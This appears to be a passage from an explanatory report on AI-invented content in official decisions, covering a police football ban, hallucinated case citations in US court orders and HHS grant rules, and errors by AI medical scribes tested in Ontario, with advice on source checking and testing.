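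The police had other reasons for concern. They had intelligence that some local people planned to arm themselves against the visitors, and fans of Legia Warsaw had caused serious disorder at Villa's ground in 2023. The MPs could not rule out political pressure. Two of the councillors in the advisory group's meetings had campaigned against the match.

Copilot's output about Amsterdam may have done more damage than the invented match. The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about the disorder there also came from a Copilot query. According to the MPs, some of this material was in the gold commander's letter of 10 October, six days before the ban. The letter described people being thrown into the river and disorder aimed at Muslim communities, but the MPs did not specify which of its claims came from Copilot.

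The sources may no longer be completely separable. Guildford had told the MPs that the claim about the river came from the Dutch commanders. Nobody recorded the video call, and the chief inspector threw away his handwritten notes after typing them up in an email on 9 October. So AI output may well have contributed to the ban, but the published evidence doesn't show how much.

Confirmation bias explains the Amsterdam errors better than it explains the match. The police had reviewed official Dutch reports that identify the person in the canal as a Maccabi fan. Officers who already thought of these fans as the attackers could easily reverse the roles without noticing. On 5 September, however, the force had no plan to ban anyone. O'Hara pointed this out when MPs suggested that officers had looked for an excuse, and the dates support him on this point.

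The invented match probably went unchallenged at first because it was a precise, plausible answer to a routine question, and the plans at the time didn't depend on it. That looks more like automation bias or inattention.

The force's beliefs may have kept it from discovering the error later. An officer with doubts about the proposed ban would have wanted to know how Maccabi's fans had behaved in London, and a call to the Metropolitan Police would have exposed the mistake. Guildford told the MPs he believed nobody had called because the item was "irrelevant", but it would have been highly relevant to anyone looking for evidence against a ban.

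### A source that a second person opens

A simple check would have caught the invented match. Whoever writes a decision paper notes the source beside each factual claim, precisely enough for someone else to find the passage. A second person then opens each source and looks for the claim. If the source is missing or doesn't support the claim, the writer corrects it, deletes it or labels it as an estimate. A chatbot's answer doesn't count as a source, because it is what needs checking. Courts and scientific journals need a version of this check for citations.

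The silver commander would have needed a match report or an official list of results to keep the sentence about West Ham. A link from Copilot would have been enough only if somebody had opened it. A colleague who looked up West Ham's results for 9 November 2023 would have found, probably within a minute, that the club played Olympiacos that day.

Checking the report's claims would have taken a reasonable amount of time. Guildford described it as eight or nine pages long. If it contained 60 factual claims and each took five minutes to check, the work would have taken five hours. The police had eight days between the ban and the meeting on 24 October.

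The same check would have caught several errors whether or not AI had produced them. Guildford called the figure of 5,000 officers a "professional assumption" about the whole operation. The Dutch commanders recalled mentioning 5,000 officers about a match in Paris. Either way, the silver commander would have had no document to cite for the Amsterdam figure. The claims about the river, the taxi drivers and the injured officers conflict with Dutch reports the force already had.

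The second person matters because writers tend to read what they remember into a source. West Midlands Police had an intelligence unit that could have done this job, but Cooke found some material had bypassed it. The officer in charge of intelligence for the match took no part in preparing the report.

The force blocked access to Copilot in response, according to LBC. This would have been a weak safeguard by itself, because the original use was unauthorised. James Arrowsmith, a lawyer quoted by Jacques, pointed out that AI also reaches offices through search engines and browser plug-ins.

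The inspectorate's final report called for robust quality checks on intelligence prepared with AI, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). It also recommended new guidance that members of advisory groups should declare any use of AI and have a person verify the output. With a declaration, Birmingham's group would have known to be careful, but not which sentence was false. Declarations also depend on people being open about what they used, and the staff in this case were not open at first. Tracing claims to their sources works even without that openness, because an invented match has no genuine record, whether a person or an AI invented it.

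### What source tracing would have missed

Some of the force's most important evidence came from a call with Dutch commanders, which a second person couldn't look up as they could a document. The closest thing to such a check would have been to send the commanders a written summary and ask them to correct it. That might have settled what they had said while they still remembered the call.

A well-sourced claim can also mislead. The police told MPs that the Dutch commanders never wanted Maccabi to play in Amsterdam again. The Dutch police confirmed the remark to the Home Affairs Committee, but explained that they had meant the clashes between fans and locals, not just the fans' behaviour. An MP also noted that the briefing on 16 October had used incidents involving other Israeli teams, one of them a baseball team, to illustrate the risk from Maccabi's supporters. Those incidents would have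 been irrelevant even if they were accurately sourced.

Checking each sentence also doesn't reveal what the writer left out. The force's evidence to the group focused heavily on the danger from Maccabi's fans and less on the danger to them from local people. Cooke also found that officers had apparently not consulted police in other countries where Maccabi had played more recently. To find these omissions, somebody would have had to look for evidence against the ban.

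Finally, the check would have come too late if the police had applied it only to the written report, because the group had already barred the fans based on oral briefings. The MPs concluded that the group had accepted the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more justification afterwards.

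## Invented sources in court orders and health grant rules

US judges justify their decisions partly by citing precedents, earlier rulings on the same legal question, in a form that lets anyone look them up. For example, "268 Ga. App. 362" means page 362 of volume 268 of the Georgia Court of Appeals' reports. Prosecutors in a Georgia murder case gave that citation for a 2004 ruling called *Bryant v. State*. A trial judge also cited the ruling in an order refusing a convicted woman a new trial. As far as the state's Supreme Court could later tell, no such ruling exists.

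Birmingham's police only advised the committee that barred the football fans. In the Georgia case, the invented source became part of the decision itself.

### How a draft becomes a ruling

*Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, notes that judges in many US state courts rely on lawyers to prepare their orders. The judge decides a request, then asks one side's lawyer, often the winner's, to write up the decision. That lawyer has already written a brief setting out their side's arguments, so the quickest way to draft the order is to copy the brief's reasoning and citations. The judge reads the draft, perhaps changes it, and signs it.

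The other side can dispute a citation in a brief, and the judge can ignore it. Once the judge signs an order that repeats the citation, it becomes part of the court's reasons, and the order binds both sides unless a court sets it aside. Quite possibly, nobody has looked up the case by then. The judge may assume that the lawyer did, and the lawyer may assume that the other side would have complained about anything false.

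### *Payne v. State*

Hannah Payne is serving life plus 13 years for the murder and false imprisonment of Kenneth Herring and for a firearm offence. She asked the trial court for a new trial. Deborah Leslie, the assistant district attorney on the case, used AI software to draft the state's briefs opposing the request and then the judge's order.

According to the Georgia Supreme Court's *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (2026), the trial court issued the order on 12 September 2025. The justices listed nine citations in it to cases that either did not exist or did not support the point. When Payne appealed, Leslie filed another brief that cited cases for points they don't support.

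The hearing in March 2026 began with whether Payne's trial lawyer had defended her properly. Court TV's *Payne appeal sent back to trial court as justices sanction prosecutor* reports that it changed course when the justices revealed what they had found. They asked Leslie whether the citations had been in the draft she gave the trial court. "No, your honor, I do not believe so," she answered, and said that the order had been revised. When the justices pointed out that the same cases were in the state's brief, she offered to explain in writing.

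A week after the court ordered that explanation, Leslie admitted in an affidavit that she had used AI and that the citations had not been independently verified. She identified 12 more bad citations in her trial-court briefs and withdrew nine from her appeal brief. But she described *Bryant* as a case that didn't support her point, when it apparently doesn't exist, and the justices found at least one more misused case that she had missed.

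On 5 May, the court vacated (cancelled) the order and told the trial court to issue a new one without false citations. Neither side's lawyers may write the new order. The court also suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months and required her to take 12 extra hours of legal training.

The majority admonished the whole district attorney's office because Leslie had filed the documents on its behalf, but two justices dissented from that part. They argued that a district attorney has to be able to trust her staff, and that this one had already apologised and acted. According to Law360's *Ga. Prosecutor Suspended Over AI Errors In Murder Case* (2026), her office had suspended Leslie and filed a complaint with the state bar. The dissenters have a point about the district attorney's personal blame, but she told the court that she was only now expanding her office's internet policies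 to cover AI, so the office had apparently left the checking to each lawyer.

The ruling does not settle whether Payne deserves a new trial, and the trial court may well refuse her one again, citing real cases. The invented cases delayed her case by nearly eight months, because the trial court had refused her request in September 2025 and in May 2026 she was again waiting for its decision.

The court has no rule against responsible use of AI by lawyers. It urged trial judges to review proposed orders carefully, since they may have been written with AI. In *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*, Berman describes another Georgia ruling five weeks later, *Henry County Schools v. Grant*. A lawyer had drafted that order too, and it relied on at least one hallucinated case, misquoted others and ignored binding precedent. The appeal judges called it "regrettable" that the trial court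 had noticed none of these errors, though the trial court may have issued the order before the decision in *Payne*.

### When an invented case survives an appeal

In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), Nimat Shahid asked a Georgia court to reopen her divorce because she had not received proper notice of it. The court refused in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases. Diana Lynch, the lawyer for Shahid's former husband, appeared to have written the order, and she had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing.

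Shahid pointed this out on appeal. Lynch ignored the point in her reply and cited 15 cases, 11 of them bogus. She used one of the bogus cases to support a demand that Shahid pay her legal fees. The Georgia Court of Appeals vacated the order, told the trial court to hold a new hearing and fined Lynch $2,500, the most it could. It made no finding about "who (or what)" had put the invented cases into the order, and said it could only speculate that AI had written Lynch's brief.

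The law firm AALRR summarises a March 2026 appeal ruling in a California dispute over a dog. Joan Pablo Torres Campos wanted shared custody of the dog, which he had owned with his former partner, Leslie Ann Munoz. Munoz's lawyer, Roxanne Chung Bonar, cited a case called *Twigg*, which does not exist. She also cited a real case, *Teegarden*, but with the wrong reference and for a point that isn't in it. The trial court ruled against Torres. His own lawyer then drafted the order, including both citations, and a family court commissioner in San Diego signed it, according to the Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations* (2026).

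Torres's lawyer then missed a deadline, and the court dismissed his appeal. Torres first complained about the invented law in his second attempt to revive the appeal. Bonar replied that the cases were "legitimate". She conceded a typing error in the reference for *Twigg* and supplied a new reference, which was also fictitious. Later she admitted that *Twigg* did not exist and said it came from a Reddit thread that her client had relied on. At the sanctions hearing, she said that both cases might have come from AI tools. Her statement is weaker evidence of AI use than Leslie's affidavit, but stronger than anything in *Shahid*.

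The California Court of Appeal revived the appeal and fined Bonar $5,000. It held that a court abuses its discretion if it relies "in material part" on fictional cases. But it left the order in place because Torres had *forfeited* his objection by not raising it in the trial court. The judges could have overlooked this, but they declined because Torres's side had itself given the court an order with unchecked citations.

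A forfeiture rule is useful because it encourages each side to check the other's citations early, when mistakes are easy to correct, and stops a party from keeping a known flaw in reserve in case it loses. But here the rule meant that Torres suffered for his lawyer's carelessness, and an order based partly on an invented case remains in force even after a higher court publicly called the case invented. The public has an interest in rulings based on real law, whichever side failed to check. In *Payne*, the justices seem to have found the false citations themselves, and they vacated the order without discussing whether Payne had objected in time.

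### The teen pregnancy grants

Laws on public spending can also require evidence. Since 2010 the US Congress has funded programmes to reduce teenage pregnancy, including $101 million for the 2026 budget year. Three quarters of the grant money is for copying programmes "proven effective through rigorous evaluation", and the rest is for developing and testing new ones. The Administrative Procedure Act requires federal agencies to justify their decisions with reasons that fit the evidence before them.

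On 23 June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published new rules requiring applicants to teach abstinence and "body literacy", roughly an understanding of how a healthy body works. Three days later HHS cancelled nearly all the existing grants. More than 50 programmes lost their funding, according to Education Week (2026). Two counties and two non-profits sued.

The new rules cited seven articles to support body literacy. The plaintiffs' brief, Public Citizen's *Mem in Support of 705 stay* (2026), says two are "simply made up". For three others, the named journal has no such article by the named author. Each of those authors had published an article with a similar title in a different journal, but the brief argues that these real articles would not have helped HHS. One is about sexually transmitted infections in adults with several partners, but HHS cited it on how adolescents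 make decisions about sex. Another reviews how well fertility-awareness methods of family planning work, but HHS cited it for the claim that girls who learn body literacy are more likely to remain abstinent.

Judge Christopher Cooper accepted this account in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), at least for that early stage of the case. He called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He did not find that anyone at HHS had used AI, and the plaintiffs only inferred it from the errors. In a later filing, Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs Reply re Motion for Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the plaintiffs said that HHS had not defended the references.

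The inference is fairly strong. A careless official might attach the wrong journal to a half-remembered article, but carelessness alone seems less likely to produce two articles that don't exist. A model that predicts likely text would be expected to attach plausible titles to real authors. But the official might have copied the list from someone else's AI-written document. Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) notes that a 2025 HHS report on American health also cited studies that nobody could find. The headline overstates the ruling, because Cooper's order doesn't mention AI.

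The false references were also a small part of the case. Cooper found the policy likely unlawful for several other reasons. The rules banned content that "normalizes" sex among minors but did not define the term. They required everyone to teach abstinence, although the evidence before him was that programmes teaching only abstinence generally don't work. They also departed sharply from earlier rules without explanation. HHS had noted a "near absence" of standards for body literacy education, and the plaintiffs' evidence, which HHS did not contest, was that no existing curriculum met the new requirements, so there was no proven programme to copy.

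If the official responsible had looked for the seven articles and found only two as cited, HHS would have had to ask whether it had any evidence that body literacy prevents pregnancy.

*Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026), issued on 19 August, barred HHS from implementing the new policy, including the rules for applicants, until the case ends. Cooper noted that HHS could invite applications again under its old criteria. He did not restore the cancelled grants, worth about $67 million according to Common Dreams. It was unclear whether his court or the specialised court for contract claims had power over them, a question that also arose over the humanities grants.

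This left the plaintiffs able to compete for new money, but without their old grants. Planned Parenthood of the Heartland had already begun laying off staff. King County, Washington, had worked on a study for three years and expected the money for it to run out within two months. In September the plaintiffs asked the court to hold the funds, according to Georgetown Law's list of filings.

### Counting cases when nobody confesses

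Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a widely used database of rulings on AI-invented material in court. It held 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people who represent themselves, but *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800. The United States accounted for 1,058 cases at the start of June, according to *Handling Hallucinations* (UNC Law Library, 2026). A separate British tracker reached 100 cases in October, including both suspected and confirmed ones, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

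The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin lists 462 cases from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 from roughly the first half of the fourth. He attributes most of the fall to better AI models and tools. Some of the fall may disappear as he finds more rulings, since he seems to add many of them late. His total grew by 879 between mid-May and late November, but the quarterly figures suggest only about 700 new cases in that time.

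Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, "all things considered". That's fair given how many documents lawyers file each year. But the database can only include invented sources that a court noticed, and two lawyers and a commissioner missed the ones in the dog case.

The count also includes cases in which nobody has shown that AI was involved. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a ruling if the court "explicitly found (or implied)" that a party relied on hallucinated material. It also includes some rulings in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, which Charlotin calls "a judgment call on my part". If the court suspects AI but nobody has admitted using it, he enters the tool as "Implied", as he did for a Canadian case in which a lawyer cited a nonexistent "British Columbia Fraudulent Transactions Act".

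Such cases are common. In an early version of the database, Burton counted 195 cases with the tool listed as "implied", 89 in which someone admitted using AI without naming the tool, and 30 that involved ChatGPT (*AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*). Research that reuses the data has the same uncertainty. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, published an analysis of 114 US cases that describes the errors as "suspected or shown" to come from AI.

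Invented citations can be counted as an AI incident even when the court has not established that AI produced them. In *State v. Smith*, a Nebraska case decided on 4 December 2026, a lawyer admitted that two cases in her brief did not exist and could not explain how they got there. She said that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" that part. The state's Supreme Court struck out the citations and the arguments built on them and referred her to its disciplinary counsel, but it did not decide where the two citations had come from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reported that a commercial tracker still listed the case among 48 documented AI incidents, in an entry that accurately noted the lawyer's denial.

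Her denial doesn't prove that AI wasn't involved, as Newsroom America points out. She could also be telling the truth about her own writing even if AI invented the cases. According to Bonar, *Twigg* came to her from a client who had relied on Reddit. A lawyer could similarly copy an invented case from a colleague's old brief or a web page. Finding out would require tracing the citation back to where it first appeared, which courts rarely need to do. The Nebraska court said that lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI. The cause matters more to people who use these counts to judge AI models, and separate totals for admitted, suspected and denied use would serve them better.

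### Four questions for each citation

Whoever signs a document can catch an invented source without knowing who or what invented it. The method is much the same as the source tracing that would have exposed the football match, but legal citations need a few extra steps. A checker should ask these questions in order, because the later ones only matter if the case exists.

1. **Does the source exist?** Look for it in an independent database, by name as well as by number, because a made-up name may carry the number of some other case. In *Shahid*, the judges looked for one of Lynch's cases by name, by citation and by what it had supposedly decided, and found nothing. The text must come from the database too. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a well-known New York case from 2023, the lawyers answered doubts about their citations with copies of the rulings, which ChatGPT had also written.

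2. **Does the quotation appear in it?** Search the full text for the exact words. If they aren't there, deleting the quotation marks is not enough. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a lawyer who did just that when told that his quotations were invented, and left his false account of the cases in place. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and a court ordered him to pay $2,500.

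3. **Does the source support the claim?** Read the relevant passage and enough around it to see whether the court was stating its own view, one side's argument or an exception. *Teegarden* fails at this step, and so do the real articles that HHS may have had in mind.

4. **Is it still good law?** A later court may have overturned the ruling. Lawyers check this with a *citator*, a service that tracks how later rulings have treated a case. For a scientific study, the nearest equivalent is to check whether the journal has retracted it.

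The first two steps take a minute or two per citation with a good database, but the third can take much longer. The third step was essential in *Payne* because the justices' list of nine cases mixed invented ones with real ones that did not support the point.

Even a brief that passes all four can harm a client. Hicks cites research in which the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped good arguments from earlier filings. A lawyer has to know the case to notice these mistakes.

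### What software can check

Software can do much of the first step. Free Law Project, the non-profit that Hicks writes for, offers a free tool that looks up one citation at a time. Another of its tools, for programmers, compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its database and flags those it can't find. Charlotin has built his own checker, PelAIkan.

A citation checker's *miss rate* is the share of bad citations it lets through, and its *false alarm rate* is the share of good ones it flags. A tool that only tests whether a case exists will miss every real case that a lawyer has misdescribed. It will also raise false alarms over real rulings that are missing from its database or cited with a typing error.

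How strictly the tool matches references affects both rates. If HHS had run its seven articles through a program that requires the exact title, author and journal, it would have flagged five. A looser program that accepts a similar title by the same author would have flagged the two invented articles and perhaps passed the other three. But the strict program would also flag every reference with an honest mistake in the wording of its title.

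Hicks gives no miss rate or false alarm rate for Free Law Project's tools, and says its citation lookup can't check whether a case supports the point it is cited for. The organisation is building a free citator and testing it on a set of good and bad law that more than 80 volunteer experts helped create.

The UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading AI research tools that search legal databases before they answer. These figures don't measure how well a citation checker works, because the tools were writing answers, not checking someone else's. Newer versions may do better. But the rates are a good reason not to verify one AI tool's citation by asking another, unless somebody then opens the case.

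Because most citations are genuine, even a low false-alarm rate can flag more real cases than invented ones. In a hypothetical example, a court checks 1,000 citations, 10 of them invented, with a program that misses 10% of the invented ones and wrongly flags 5% of the real ones. The program would catch nine invented citations and wrongly flag about 50 real ones. A clerk could look up all the flagged cases in an hour or two. But if the court's software automatically rejected every flagged filing, most of the lawyers affected would have cited real cases.

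A court could run this kind of check on every proposed order before the judge signs it. In San Diego, a search for *Twigg* would have found no such case. The check might have flagged *Teegarden* for its wrong reference, but somebody would still have had to read the case to learn that it did not support Bonar's argument.

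## Errors in AI-written medical notes

An error in a patient's notes can be harder to check than a false legal citation, which a judge can look up. The notes are often the only lasting record of the visit, so a doctor who doubts a line may have only memory to check it against. In many clinics, a generative model now drafts these notes. The College of Physicians and Surgeons of Ontario (CPSO) defines an *AI scribe* as a tool that captures the conversation between clinician and patient and summarises it as a note for the clinician to review. About 28% of Canadian physicians use one, according to Will Falk, a consultant quoted in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026).

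Ontario's purchasing agency tested AI scribes before it approved any. Evaluators found mistakes in notes from all 20 products the agency later approved, but their findings had very little effect on the decision.

### From conversation to record

Speech recognition software transcribes the recording. A language model then turns the transcript into a note, usually under fixed headings for what the patient reported, what the clinician found on examination, the diagnosis and the plan. The clinician edits the draft and accepts it into the patient's record.

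An AI scribe can make mistakes when it transcribes a conversation or when it writes the note. Transcription only has to be faithful to what people said, but the review *For the record* points out that writing the note takes judgement, because the model has to select what matters clinically and decide what it can safely leave out. *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (Glauser, 2026) describes a scribe that transcribed "Iran" as "Iraq", an error the doctor corrected. Even with a perfect transcript, a model can record a planned heart test as already done.

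Some errors in AI-written notes start with an interpreter's mistake. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated consultations containing 20 interpreter errors. One scribe repeated 11 of them in its notes and the other repeated 12. Of the 10 errors in interpreting the patient's words, one scribe repeated 8 and the other repeated all 10.

The next clinician relies on the note for a colleague's findings and may renew a prescription from its list of medicines. One product in Supply Ontario's *Tender-20123*, a set of profiles of approved scribes, also writes referral letters from the conversation, so a mistake in the note may be repeated in the letter a specialist receives. C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026) reports that several vendors are adding billing support and automatic form-filling. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical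 Note Generation* (2026) notes that missing information can affect payment as well as care.

### What Ontario's evaluators found

Ontario's auditor general, Shelley Spence, described the tests in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026). Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, had set up a list of approved AI scribes, which took effect in April 2025. Clinicians may buy from the list but don't have to.

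Supply Ontario sent every vendor the same two simulated recordings of consultations. The vendors ran their own products on them and sent back the notes. Medical professionals from two provincial health bodies, OntarioMD and Ontario Health, then judged whether the notes were accurate and complete. Spence's staff did no testing of their own. They went through the evaluators' comments on the 20 approved products and counted the mistakes:

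- Nine products fabricated information. Some added steps to the treatment plan, such as blood tests or a referral for therapy, that nobody had mentioned. Notes also stated that there were "no masses found", although the recordings contained no discussion of this.
- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two consultations, and six of these did so in both.

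The invented "no masses found" could do serious harm. No examination took place, but the phrase reads like the result of one, so a later doctor might decide not to examine the patient.

The vendors signed a statement that the notes were unedited, but Supply Ontario did not ask for a live demonstration. A language model can write a different note each time, so a vendor could have run the same recording several times and submitted the best note. If a product made a mistake in half its attempts, five attempts would give a 97% chance of at least one note without mistakes. Spence reported no evidence that anyone did this, and given the number of mistakes, it seems that either few vendors did or it didn't help them much.

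### How an inaccurate product passes

Supply Ontario scored each product out of 530 and approved those with at least 371 points. Accuracy of the notes was worth 20 points, or 4%. A vendor's presence in Ontario, which included factors such as ownership and headquarters location, was worth 159 points, or 30%. Vendors could earn 53 points by accepting the agency's standard contract without changes.

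The average approved product scored 405 overall, including 12 out of 20 for accuracy. It would have passed even with a zero for accuracy, because its other scores totaled 393 and no criterion had a minimum score at this stage.

This can favour the worse product. For example, an Ontario company might sell Product A, which writes unreliable notes, while a foreign company sells Product B, which writes very good ones.

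| Criterion | Maximum | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 150 | 50 |
| Accuracy of notes | 20 | 2 | 19 |
| Everything else | 351 | 280 | 300 |
| Total | 530 | 432 | 369 |

Supply Ontario would approve A and reject B, whose total of 369 is two points short of the pass mark. If it also required at least 14 out of 20 for accuracy, A would fail too, but B's total would not change. To approve B, the better product, the agency would have to change the weights or lower the pass mark. If accuracy and presence in Ontario swapped weights, B would score about 457 and A about 315.

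Spence recommended minimum scores and higher weights for accuracy, security, privacy and bias. Supply Ontario refused to raise the weights, saying that the scores and an earlier round of mandatory requirements together gave these matters enough importance. But in that round, vendors only had to declare that their products met the requirements, including one for comprehensive notes. The agency agreed to set minimum scores in future AI purchases, with an emphasis on security and privacy, but did not mention accuracy.

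Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two Ontario doctors who use scribes, think the agency's trust in vendors' own statements matters more than the hallucinations. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run*, they point out that 11 of the 20 vendors had supplied no independent security audit. They add that the Investigative Journalism Foundation found that one approved vendor had used testimonials from doctors who don't exist.

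### Old tests, careful doctors and no reported harm

Falk objected that the tests dated from 2024 and that newer AI systems are better. Henry Li, an emergency physician who helped to develop a scribe, made the same point to Glauser. The objection is reasonable because language models have improved a great deal since then, and the tests can't show how often today's versions make these mistakes. Supply Ontario could get some idea quite cheaply by running the same two recordings through the current versions.

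Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible, said the mistakes had arisen in a review of products that was "not actually in operational use with doctors", according to a Canadian Press report carried by CJME. The mistakes did come from test recordings, but the products that made them then went on the approved list. Doctors were also already using scribes, and Spence told reporters that her own doctor had used one at a recent appointment.

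The defenders mainly argue that doctors check the notes. "Every serious deployment assumes clinician review of AI generated notes," Falk said. CPSO's *Using AI scribes in your practice* (2024) tells doctors to review a note before it enters the record and holds them responsible for its accuracy. Bolu Ogunyemi, president of the Canadian Medical Association, compared the task to correcting a medical student's notes.

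A doctor who reads the draft straight after the visit has a good chance of noticing the wrong drug. An omission is harder to catch because the doctor has to remember what is missing. Crawford also told reporters that doctors make any final decision on prescribing, according to CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing* (2026). That gives some protection on the day of the visit, but six months later the decision may be made by a different doctor who knows only what is in the note.

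Officials also said they had no reports of patient harm involving the roughly 5,000 Ontario physicians concerned, according to Gluckstein Lawyers' *Double Checking Doctor Notes*. If scribes often caused sudden, obvious injuries, officials would probably have received some reports. But slower harm could easily go unreported. If a note leaves out a patient's depression and the next doctor doesn't ask about it, the patient and doctor may never connect the poor care with the scribe. Anyone who investigated would probably start with the same note, which wouldn't mention the depression.

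### A review that the software didn't require

The province's case depends on doctors reviewing the notes. OntarioMD gave doctors guidelines on how to check them, but Supply Ontario did not require the scribes to ask doctors to confirm that they had done so. A busy doctor could therefore accept a draft without reading it, and the clinic might not be able to tell.

Spence recommended a compulsory confirmation step. Supply Ontario agreed to work with vendors to determine whether this would be feasible for future purchases. That commitment does not cover products already on the list.

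A confirmation button could be useful even though a doctor can click it without reading the note. The software could keep unconfirmed notes out of referral letters and billing, and it could log how long each draft stayed open. A clinic could then see whether a doctor was confirming long notes after three seconds, which is too short a time to read them.

Without such a step, the duty to review mainly determines who is to blame. The Canadian Medical Protective Association (CMPA), which advises doctors on legal risk, warns that a patient injured by an unreviewed entry may sue or complain to the regulator. It adds that AI scribe companies' terms of use often make the doctor responsible for the note.

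### Error rates in real visits and newer products

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures from real visits. In July and August 2024, 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. They found omissions in 18% of the rated drafts, hallucinations in 11.5%, and parts of the conversation that were misattributed or included by accident in 9.3%. About two thirds of the drafts had no faults.

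The doctors also rated, from 0 to 5, how much harm each mistake could do if nobody corrected it. Nineteen drafts, or 5.3%, contained a mistake rated 4 or 5. One draft for a patient with ankle pain included an instruction to start taking aspirin, which the doctor had not proposed, and another wrongly listed the patient as having diabetes. Mistakes rated 2 included listing a spouse's anxiety medicine as the patient's.

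These doctors were volunteers who judged notes of their own visits, so they may have overlooked some omissions. Taylor and colleagues also found that doctors had left 15% of 960 notes unchanged. Many drafts needed no correction, so this doesn't show that the doctors skipped the review.

In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a study in a single medical group, doctors audited random notes from their own visits. They reported that hallucinations and omissions were infrequent and considered the scribe safe as long as they reviewed every note.

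The Davis visits took place in 2024, so the results are about as old as Ontario's tests. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested newer products. They ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026, and collected 565 notes. None of the consultations involved a real patient. Some were recordings of British doctors with actors, some were American encounters, and the team wrote the other 40. An AI model searched the notes for mistakes, two models then tried to refute each reported mistake, and a third settled disagreements.

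After this process, at least one mistake remained in 31% of the notes, ranging from 21% for the best product to 42% for the worst. Two doctors checked separate samples of the remaining mistakes. One agreed that 20 of 21 were mistakes, and the other agreed on all 12.

Some of the mistakes closely resemble those from Ontario. One scribe replaced ibuprofen, which the patient took for menstrual cramps, with a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. Two of the three scribes recorded physical examinations in their notes of telephone consultations. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy. A later doctor might then withhold aspirin from someone with a suspected heart attack.

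The test was harder than normal use in one respect, because the scribes had no patient records to draw on, so they often invented a patient's name or sex. Excluding invented identities and dates, the share of notes with a mistake falls to 25%. Newer products may well be better than the 2024 ones, but they still make serious mistakes.

The share of notes found to contain errors also depends on who reviews them and what standards they use. Fox and colleagues had a fifth of the notes reviewed again under different standards, and the share with a mistake ranged from 28% to 97%. They describe a similar gap in a scribe vendor's study of 385 consultations in five countries, by Bergman and colleagues. An automated reviewer found errors in 24% of the AI notes, while clinicians working without help found them in 6%.

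Rates per sentence look much lower. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a study by Asgari and colleagues, in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from notes written by language models. They judged 1.47% to be hallucinated, and 44% of those could have affected diagnosis or treatment. If each note had 20 sentences and hallucinations fell at random, about 26% of notes would contain at least one, and about 12% would contain one that could affect diagnosis or treatment. Hallucinations probably cluster in difficult consultations, so the real shares would be somewhat lower.

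Doctors make mistakes in their notes too. In another vendor's study, by Palm and colleagues, reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and in 20% of notes that physicians wrote about the same visits. An apparently stricter comparison by Reddy and colleagues tested 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers on five standard cases. Thirty raters who didn't know which notes were AI-written scored the AI notes lower on every measure of quality. These results don't support the idea that an AI scribe writes a better record, though it could still be worth using if it gives the doctor more time to listen.

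### Testing before purchase

Two recordings are too few to judge a scribe. If 5.3% of a product's notes contain a serious mistake, as at Davis, there is a 90% chance that the notes from two consultations will contain none. A buyer would need about 55 recordings for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such mistake, and more to estimate the rate. Testing 20 products this way would produce 1,100 notes, which evaluators could check in under 200 hours at ten minutes each. That is not much time for software that thousands of doctors will use.

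A buyer should also base the minimum standard on specific mistakes. The approved products in Ontario averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy even though most had recorded the wrong drug, so a pass mark of 10 would probably have excluded few of them. A limit on the share of notes with a wrong drug or an invented finding would be harder to meet just by producing well-organised notes. Because error counts vary so much with the standard used, the same reviewers would have to apply the same written rules to every product.

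*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion paper to the census, found that language models could check what a note contained but did little better than chance at noticing what it left out. Clinicians who use automated reviewers would still have to look for missing details themselves, such as those about mental health.

Live demonstrations are evidently practical. Canada Health Infoway, which funded year-long AI scribe licences for up to 10,000 clinicians across the country, included demonstrations in its selection of vendors, according to the C.D. Howe Institute. Since April 2025, England's National Health Service has told hospitals and clinicians to use only scribes registered as medical devices, whereas Canada's device rules generally don't cover scribes.

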